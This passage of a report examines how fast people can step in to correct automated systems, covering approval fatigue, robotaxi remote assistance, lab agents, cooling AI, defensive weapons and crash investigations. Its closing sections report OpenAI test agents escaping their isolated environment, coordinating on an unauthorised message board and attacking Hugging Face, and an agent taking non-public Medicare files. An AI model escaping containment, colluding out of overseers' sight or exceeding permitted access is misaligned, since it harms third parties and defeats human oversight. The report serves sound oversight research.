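If an operator checks *N* screens in turn for *g* seconds each, the probability that a problem starts on a screen they aren't watching is (*N* − 1)/*N*. The operator then takes up to (*N* − 1)*g* seconds to reach that screen, or half of that on average. The table uses 7 seconds per screen, the shortest time after which Lu and colleagues found that extra viewing helped little with the layout.

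| Screens | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 s |
| 2 | 1.8 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 7.9 s | 21 s |
| 10 | 28 s | 63 s |

With four screens, the average delay is already too long to save the robot dog that was 5 seconds from an obstacle, even without counting the time the operator takes to reach for a button. Real operators can be faster, since they may notice movement out of the corner of an eye and need less than 7 seconds to check a scene they saw half a minute ago, but they may also look straight at a problem and miss it.

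### Approving an agent's actions, again and again

Requiring approval makes the system wait for a person, but it creates a problem that Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. When an agent asks permission for every step, its user gets into the habit of saying yes and, after enough harmless requests, stops reading them closely.

The amount of material to check makes this worse. To judge a request properly, the user would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it chose and the values it passed to them, usually while doing their own work. People take shortcuts instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

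Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills it requires, and that companies may then build the resulting carelessness into later models. If a developer counts every approval as a success, a tired person's quick "yes" rewards whatever made the request easy to approve without careful review, such as a short and confident summary.

The position paper makes a stronger case for the direction of the effect than for its size. It draws on decades of automation research, early studies of AI users and developers' accounts of how dull the work has become, but it doesn't measure how many wrong actions people approve after the tenth request compared with the hundredth. The agents' mistakes it describes are digital, such as deleted files and unauthorised payments. People might read requests more carefully when a robot arm is about to move beside them, or they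 might get used to that too.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, some of which suit physical machines better than others. Like Liu and Xu, they would have software check whatever needs no judgement, so that people can attend to the actions that do. For a robot arm, software could check the speed and reach of each movement, while a person decides whether the bottle should be opened at all. They also propose that people review related actions as a group. This makes the purpose of the actions easier to see, but for a robot it also means approving a longer stretch of movement at once.

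The most useful way to find out how well oversight works is probably to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. A laboratory could do this safely by sending a wrong command with the motors disabled. Falling review times could be an earlier warning sign, particularly if the agent's plans are getting longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game them, for instance by leaving a request open for a minute without reading it.

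They also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and ensuring that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit when it goes ahead. These measures cost money, which is presumably why systems more often just ask a person to click "allow".

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is already under way. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that explanations can be wrong and that users rarely study them. The second objection seems more serious for robots, because a good display could show an arm's planned path in the actual room, and people can check a picture faster than a list of coordinates.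 However, people might stop looking at the picture after hundreds of requests.

### How far the driving results apply to robots

Most participants in these studies knew they were in an experiment and that something was likely to happen, which probably made them faster than people who are surprised. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, so even one recent failure speeds people up. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

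People sometimes react faster on the road than in the laboratory, though. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. Training and alertness are likely reasons. Attentive people can also catch mistakes without an alert. Dixit and colleagues describe 69 occasions when Google's test drivers took control for safety reasons, and Google's simulations suggested that 13 of them would otherwise have ended in a collision. Reports of successful interventions can't show how often drivers failed to step in when they should have.

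Well-timed warnings shorten the response further. In the simulator experiment *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, a request to watch the road, given 30 seconds before the takeover, cut the time drivers took to look up from about 2 seconds to under half a second in most cases. A robot could give similar notice before a planned risky step, such as lifting a full flask, but not before a mistake it hasn't detected. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

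The few seconds a driver needs to respond are a poor guide to how long an operator in a factory or chemical plant needs. Many industrial processes develop over minutes, and the operator can often ask a colleague. But the operator may have to find the cause of an alarm among hundreds of instruments before knowing what to shut, whereas a driver controls one familiar machine with two pedals and a wheel.

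The largest gap is in knowing when to start timing a response. In most experiments, an alert or a sudden obstacle marks the start, but many real interventions have no such moment. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), a study by the driverless-car company Waymo, argues that response times from controlled experiments transfer poorly to ordinary traffic, both for this reason and because people's responses depend on the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) had to work backwards from the moment the automation switched off, since many drivers took over without a request. That method can show what a driver did first, but not how long the problem had been visible.

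The same difficulty would arise with an AI-controlled robot whose movements look normal until it hits something. The starting point could be the wrong line in its program, the first movement towards the wrong table, or the moment when a watcher could reasonably have known. Neither these experiments nor Anthropic's tests with robot dogs timed how long a person took to recognise and stop a mistake by a robot controlled by a language model. At present, a takeover button is often the only part of human control that anyone has documented, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating such a button as proof that the control is effective.

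Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing equipment. They would need to make the robot move wrongly at recorded times, after hours of uneventful work, without telling the supervisors when or how it would fail. They would also need to count the failures that supervisors missed and the harmless movements that supervisors stopped, because a supervisor could achieve fast reaction times by stopping the robot at every small movement.

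## Records from machines in service

Companies, laboratories and armed forces that run automated machines every day have had to choose which decisions to leave to people. They have based that choice mostly on how long each decision can wait.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving cars or trucks about the people who help their vehicles remotely. All seven employ such workers, but none would reveal how often the workers step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

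Most of these remote workers can advise a vehicle but can't drive it. They might help when a road is closed in an unusual way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

The companies leave collision avoidance to the vehicle because a remote worker would be too slow. If a child steps out 15 m ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), and the car brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 9 m to stop, so it must start braking within 0.54 seconds. Waymo told the senator that the typical one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Sending the image to a worker and the command back would therefore take 0.3 seconds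 for an American centre and 0.5 for one in the Philippines, leaving the worker 0.24 or 0.04 seconds to see the child and react. People in the New Zealand experiment took about a quarter of a second to click on a target they were expecting, and drivers take over a second to brake for something unexpected.

The questions that Waymo's cars send to people are less urgent, ranging from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle. Answers arrive in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car's software keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers. At Motional, another of the seven companies, the car has usually stopped or is moving very slowly by the time someone helps.

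Markey's office argues that network delays could make this arrangement dangerous. The average one-way delays it collected range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case is 500. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second seems unlikely to matter much when the person takes several seconds to answer.

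A bigger problem is that the scene can change while the remote worker is thinking, so the vehicle has to check the advice against its sensor data when the advice arrives. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check doesn't always work. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

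Tesla allows its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a car themselves, but only if it is stationary or barely moving when they take over, and never faster than 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 m during a 300-millisecond delay, compared with 8.7 m at 65 mph.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to creep out of the lane at 2 mph. The usual advice to stop and ask for help isn't enough there because waiting is dangerous. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

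### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker. According to Waymo (2026), the 70 include the team that responds to collisions and talks to the police. That is far more vehicles per person than the nine to twelve drones per pilot implied by the earlier fleet study, but the jobs differ, and many of Waymo's cars are parked or charging at any given moment.

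The company reports that its cars complete over 400,000 trips and drive more than 4 million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work in that time. Even if they never paused between requests, they could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each trip, or about 11 seconds per mile. If the cars average 20 mph when they are driving, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per worker.

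Waymo says the 70 workers don't watch the cars at all, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the fleet. Each request goes to a general pool of workers, and whoever takes it returns to the pool after answering. Tesla's staff likewise connect to a car only when its software assigns them a request from the car or a passenger.

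This arrangement avoids much of the trouble people have with long watches, because the workers have a definite task each time they look at a screen. But, like the queue in the earlier example, it relies on each machine to detect when it needs help. Hiring more remote staff would shorten the wait for an answer but wouldn't help a car that misread a scene with high confidence and so sent no request.

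Companies can also reduce demand for help when staff are busy. Zoox monitors its workers' load in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This is a sensible way to limit queues, although cars already carrying passengers will still need help. Work schedules also vary. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's take ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work.

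Whether the car should make the fast decisions depends on how well it drives. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. If that comparison is fair, requiring a person to approve each manoeuvre would probably make the cars more dangerous. However, the figure is the company's own, and it covers the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the remote staff contribute.

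### A laser that Claude learned to recover

Language models have a more direct role in some laboratories. QuEra builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers, and each laser has to stay at an exact frequency. Vibration or a temperature change can knock a laser off that frequency into a state that looks stable but is wrong. Correcting this takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and at night the expert used to have to drive to the laboratory first.

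QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) says the company let Claude work on this problem using about $0.7 million of test equipment. Claude proposed a way to recover the laser, tried it on the hardware, read the measurements and revised its approach. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of this and similar projects, adds that QuEra divided the work among four instances of Claude. One suggested an improvement, another wrote it into the program, a third ran the program on the laser and the fourth studied the results. They repeated this hundreds of times, overnight and unattended.

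The finished program runs without Claude. In tests with seven kinds of disturbance, it recovered the laser 695 times out of 700, in 0.9 to 14 seconds. In the other five, it correctly reported that it had failed, and the laser was back at the right frequency before the next trial. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own, and the program recovered it every time. Nobody could supervise a one-second recovery step by step, but people can read the program beforehand and check the laser's frequency afterwards.

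QuEra then had Claude adjust twelve settings that affect how steadily the laser holds its frequency. Claude tested about 12,500 combinations. If one made the laser lose its lock, the system detected this and reverted the change. The best combination cut the remaining noise to a fifth, and the laser ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock. At the previous rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost its lock about 30 times in that period.

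An instrument that Claude couldn't optimise against confirmed the improvement. An experienced specialist had tuned the same laser by hand and matched Claude's result across most of the range, but had missed a source of noise that the usual instruments didn't show. Claude recalculated the noise across the whole range after every adjustment, which a person would find tedious to do thousands of times.

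noze reports 363 tuning experiments over 16 unattended hours, or one every 2.6 minutes. That count probably covers only part of the work, or groups many combinations into one experiment. A person could follow experiments at that pace if they stayed up all night, but QuEra's purpose was to avoid needing anyone there.

QuEra says that people set the limits, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. If Claude was working unattended, they can't have reviewed every step as it happened, so much of the review presumably took place the next day. The review was still useful, because the company's laser expert stopped Claude more than once from pursuing results that looked right but weren't.

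noze reports that Claude often waited for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. At one experiment every 2.6 minutes, a nine-hour wait would mean about 200 fewer experiments. The QuEra team preferred these delays to an agent that wasn't cautious enough, but another laboratory might be tempted to turn off the requests for confirmation.

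Mistakes in this project also did unusually little harm. A bad setting wasted some time, and software could restore the previous one. Claude was working on a test system, so it couldn't ruin a customer's calculation. QuEra plans to use the recovery program next on its working quantum computers, where a laser fault in the middle of a long calculation could spoil the result.

### When a laboratory agent needs an expert

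Claude made a more damaging mistake with the foaming protein samples at Genentech. According to noze, it retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles, until experts told it to move to a clean well and mix less. An agent that retries quickly can spoil a sample before a technician returns to the bench.

Tetsuwan Scientific's system handled a similar problem better. A camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding, and the system looked for other equipment that might help. It then messaged researchers on Slack, the workplace chat service, proposing to move the tube to a centrifuge and spin it gently. The tube could be left until they replied, so asking first had little downside.

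Zhu and Cai also mention a project in which an agent asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure. They suggest that people contribute most at decision points and when something unusual happens, rather than by approving every routine action. They add that these examples can't show when an agent should ask, especially if one person supervises many agents. This is hard to settle because, as the Genentech case shows, an agent can't be relied on to ask about a problem it has mistaken for a routine one.

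Some agents also decide what to do next without asking a person. An agent at Carnegie Mellon University was measuring how a response changed with a substance's concentration. The readings in the first run reached the instrument's limit, so the agent discarded that plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again. It accepted the second result without consulting anyone. The error wasted one plate, and a laboratory might reasonably prefer that to having a scientist wait beside the machine.

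The Carnegie Mellon researchers also deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate and a disconnected camera. The system blocked all six before any device moved, but six successes are too few to distinguish a nearly perfect system from one that would catch only two-thirds of faults.

An agent can also stop an experiment that is going well. At the University of Washington, a researcher had one supervise a qPCR, a procedure that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. According to Anthropic, the agent watches the measurements and halts the procedure at the right moment. Each cycle typically takes a minute or more, so even a model that needs 10 or 20 seconds to reply can keep up.

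The University of Maryland QLab restricts its agent more tightly. The agent adjusts an experiment with electrically trapped atoms, and each command needs an authorisation tied to its exact contents before it can reach the hardware. A person can issue that authorisation by hand. If someone approves one voltage, the agent can't use the same approval for another. The equipment therefore receives only values that were approved, but a person who issues every authorisation has to give many more approvals than someone who approves only the plan.

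Results from older laboratory agents are a reason for caution. Zhu and Cai describe Coscientist, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments with partial autonomy. It worked on six tasks, which is too few to estimate how often a dangerous mistake would occur. In a 2025 study of agents operating a microscope, agents that answered questions about the subject well didn't reliably do competent laboratory work. Some also departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking". Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model that can answer questions about an instrument still may not be able to operate it.

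### Cooling a data centre

Cooling systems usually leave people much more time. In the best-known example of AI control, Google's AI company DeepMind began in 2016 by recommending settings for the pumps, fans and cooling towers in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and made the changes themselves, which took considerable effort.

In 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that the AI was setting the controls directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose a combination that met the safety limits. It discarded options whose predicted effects were too uncertain. A local control system then checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, who could switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules. Google reported average energy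 savings of about 30%.

The operators had moved from approving each change to setting limits and watching the results. Five minutes between instructions is enough time to read a temperature chart and ask a colleague about it. But the AI was a specialised prediction system and the announcement is eight years old, so it is weak evidence of how a current language model would handle the same controls. In a later trial, published in 2022, DeepMind and the cooling company Trane used another specialised system in two commercial buildings and reported savings of 9% and 13%.

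The available time also depends on how much cold water the plant holds. Suppose a data hall gives off 1 megawatt of heat and its cooling stops. If only 2,000 cubic metres of air absorbed the heat, the air would warm by 10 °C in about 24 seconds. If 50 cubic metres of chilled water kept circulating, the same rise would take about 35 minutes. In a real hall, the walls and equipment also absorb heat, but turning off the wrong pump could still remove nearly all of the time that makes this process easy to supervise.

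### Weapons that people switch on in advance

An opinion piece in Observer argues that security robots follow the same rule everywhere, "robots observe, humans decide." Boston Dynamics robot dogs, for example, patrol American data centres and look for anything unusual, while people choose the response. The rule works when guards have time to look at the video and send someone, but some defensive weapons have worked differently for decades.

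Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun as a last defence against missiles. The US Navy's version, Phalanx, can search for a target, assess whether it is a threat, track it and fire without a separate human decision for each shot. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers the last 2 km in under 7 seconds. A crew that first sees it 20 km away has about 67 seconds, or less if the missile is faster. Systems that protect tanks have even less time, because a rocket fired from 100 m away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second.

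The crew therefore makes its main decision earlier, when it chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode. Depending on the system, people also decide in advance which area it covers and what counts as a threat. They can still order it to hold fire, but they may not have time to judge each target. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre estimated in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could select and attack targets under human supervision.

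The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally give autonomous weapons a special review, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption covers targeting objects such as incoming missiles, but not selecting people as targets.

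A decision made in advance can turn out wrong if conditions change. If a friendly aircraft flies into the area after the crew activates the gun, the crew has to notice it before the system mistakes it for a threat. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that countries restrict where and for how long autonomous weapons operate, partly so that people can foresee such changes. It also called for people to be able to intervene in time, which is much easier while the weapon is waiting than once a missile is a few seconds away.

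Attack drones can involve a similar decision over a shorter period. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes drones whose software completes the final approach after an operator has chosen the target. The drone can then continue when jamming cuts its radio link, but the operator may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian appears. The operator therefore has to decide before the final approach begins.

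The table sets out the main cases. The times for the braking car and the ship's gun come from the examples above.

| Machine | Time between its decisions | Time for a person to step in | What people do | People and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car avoiding a collision | Fractions of a second | About 0.5 s, including network delays | Nothing at that moment | No remote driver |
| Waymo car asking for advice | Whenever it needs help | Usually seconds or longer | Answer a question or suggest a path | About 70 on duty for over 3,000 cars |
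| QuEra's recovery program | 0.9–14 s per recovery | Too short for step-by-step control | Check the program beforehand | Nobody needed during a recovery |
| Claude tuning QuEra's laser | About 2.6 minutes per experiment | Often hours, since bad settings are reversible | Set limits and check results | A small team for one test system |
| Google's cooling AI in 2018 | 5 minutes | Usually minutes | Set limits and take back control | Not published |
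| Warship's last-defence gun | Fractions of a second | Under 7 s | Switch on automatic mode or hold fire | One crew for a ship's weapons |

### What operators choose to publish

Most of these figures come from organisations that want to sell or defend their machines. Waymo withheld its intervention rates, its official ratios of operators to vehicles and its detailed incident records, saying competitors could use them. That may be true, but an outsider would need them to judge whether 70 people are enough. A ratio alone can't show how many requests went unanswered or how long the slowest answers took.

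TÜV SÜD, a certification company, visited one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that its practices matched industry guidance. The audit covered training and daily operations, and checked that the staff were giving advice rather than driving. Following the guidance does not show what share of the cars' mistakes people catch.

The laboratory accounts are more open about failures than company announcements usually are, but they come from early users whom Anthropic had invited to try its hardware standard. Projects that went badly may never have been reported. The laboratories also used equipment they knew well and had experts who could explain problems such as bubbles or a misleading laser signal. A company that connects the same model to an unfamiliar machine may have nobody who can explain such problems.

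The machines with the longest records are also the least like a language-model agent. Robotaxis, cooling systems and ship defences run specialised software with a narrow set of actions, and their operators have spent years learning how they fail. Laboratories that use language models have only months of experience, and at QuEra the best-performing program no longer uses the model once it is running. To judge whether people could supervise a general-purpose agent in the same way, researchers would need to know how often it acted wrongly without asking for help, and how long each mistake remained reversible.

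## Incidents in which people noticed too late

Modern vehicles and computers record what they do, so after an accident investigators can often work out how long a mistake could still have been corrected. One of the most detailed reconstructions is of an accident involving a car with a person in the driver's seat whose job was to watch it.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video of the operator.

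| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before impact | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s before | First detects the pedestrian, as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for 1 s | Still looking down |
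| About 1 s before | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | Travels at 37 mph | Brakes |

The car detected the pedestrian early but didn't predict where she was going. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it often treated her as stationary. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

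The stopping-distance formula gives a rough estimate of when the collision became unavoidable. Police calculated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². From 44 mph it would have needed about 22 m to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Drivers in the experiments described earlier took about 1.1 seconds on average to brake for an unexpected object, so an average driver would have had to see the pedestrian at least 2.2 seconds before the impact. A driver who needed the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow would have had to see her 3.6 seconds before it.

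The operator was looking down throughout that period. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The pedestrian appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that they could see much further than the video suggests.

Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, so the car had less time to react than a person would have had. Within those limits, it needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact to avoid the crash, but it recognised the emergency only about 1.2 seconds before. It then waited another second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If a crash was already unavoidable, the system didn't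 brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late even for someone expecting it. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, so an alert at the moment the car detected the emergency would probably also have come too late.

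The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of road less than half an hour earlier. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and it criticised Uber for failing to supervise its operators or guard against this effect.

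Better software could have prevented the crash despite her lapse. Uber claimed afterward that its revised system would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). At that point the car was about 80 m away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop within Uber's gentle braking limits. Uber was assessing its own product, but the arithmetic makes its claim plausible.

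### Patriot crews who trusted the screen

People can also watch closely and still make the wrong decision. Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait fired at what the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. The target was a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, and both airmen died.

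The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. That is far longer than the Tempe operator would have had, but the crew could do little to check the classification. The Tornado hadn't answered an electronic request to identify itself, possibly because of an equipment fault. Some of the crew's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they lacked a wider view of the aircraft around them. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

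The crew believed the missile was coming for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. More time would have helped only if it had given them better information.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a false missile track while its launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, intending only to prepare them for firing. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without a separate step by the crew.

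A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that the system was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas this war involved about 41,000 allied flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks. That is more than 4,500 flights for every attack. If all those flights had passed within range, a system that mistook one in 4,500 for a missile would have reported about as many false attacks as real ones, so crews who trusted it would have been wrong about half the time they fired.

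The Tornado was lost mainly because of poor information, and the F/A-18 mainly because of the design of the firing procedure. Time pressure contributed to both losses because a crew that believes a missile is about to hit can't wait for certainty.

### The robotaxi that started moving again

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, the Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, but she survived.

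Cruise's claim that the first impact was unavoidable is open to doubt. The car was tracking both the pedestrian and the other vehicle but didn't predict that they were about to collide. It could have braked much sooner than it did, even if it had reacted only when she entered its lane.

The car treated the crash as a side impact and then pulled forward, although several of its sensors indicated that someone was underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports three errors found by the engineering consultancy Exponent: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Without those errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

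Cruise had remote staff, but the car set off almost immediately, so they had no time to assess the scene. California's Department of Motor Vehicles put the car's speed during this manoeuvre at about 7 mph. At that top speed, it would have taken between 2 and 4 seconds to travel 20 feet, depending on how quickly it sped up and slowed down. A remote worker would have had that long to receive the images, realise that a person was under the car and send a stop command. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw that evening.

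The software's design was decisive because the car didn't need to move. If the software had required a person's permission to drive on after hitting someone, as the shuttle in Texas does after stopping for an obstacle, the car would have stayed still however long the remote staff took to reply. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump in traffic but dangerous when someone is under the car, and the software couldn't tell the two situations apart. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

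Outsiders took longer to learn what had happened. Fortune reports that before the end of the month, regulators had accused Cruise of withholding important details from them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Recent incidents involving language-model agents lasted much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The compromise took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

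METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

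That is roughly nine messages and files a minute, day and night. At 10 seconds each, a person would have needed about 194 hours, or eight days without a break, to review them all. The exchange took little more than five days, so nobody could have followed it in full as it happened. But a single message between supposedly isolated agents was enough to show that something was wrong.

People at OpenAI had in fact noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier.

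| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and the test that was using it | Advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | Shut the service down and revoked credentials, but resumed testing on 7 July |
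| 13–16 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion | Removed the intruder and disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI read the disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

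According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. The main problem was therefore that recorded information didn't reach the right people or that they didn't understand it.

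OpenAI connected its agents to the attack partly by chance. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but couldn't establish why so many ended at once. Even after OpenAI identified its agents, shutting down the models took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

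Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems sooner, within a few days of the first intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort security alerts helped flag the attack. Other AI agents then examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would normally take days. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response was slower before.

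OpenAI also had an automatic check but wasn't using it in these tests. It had run the models without the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure what the models were capable of. When it later ran one of its review systems on records from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran this test itself, with hindsight, and doesn't report how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged. If the system had interrupted thousands of harmless tests, people might have started to ignore it.

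### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

An earlier incident came to light only because of the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research government spending on medicines. The agent entered a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

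Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security problems. The agency's security team opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

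| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days |
| From that record to the email | 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | About 1.5 days |
| From reading it to confirming the weakness | About 4 days |

More than 60% of the roughly 88 days passed before anyone is known to have noticed the incident. After that, somebody knew, but the affected agency either hadn't heard or was still checking. The Australian government focused on this later delay. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both how long OpenAI took and its use of a public mailbox.

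OpenAI's email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved. The statement also covers activity affecting three other government bodies, although in at least one case the agents seem to have obtained only public data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded better.

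People could have dealt with either incident without fast reflexes. If someone had read and understood an early enough alert the same day, they could still have prevented nearly all of the attack on Hugging Face. The access to Medicare seems to have lasted no more than about an hour, so a daily check would have come too late to stop it but could have cut the reporting delay by weeks.

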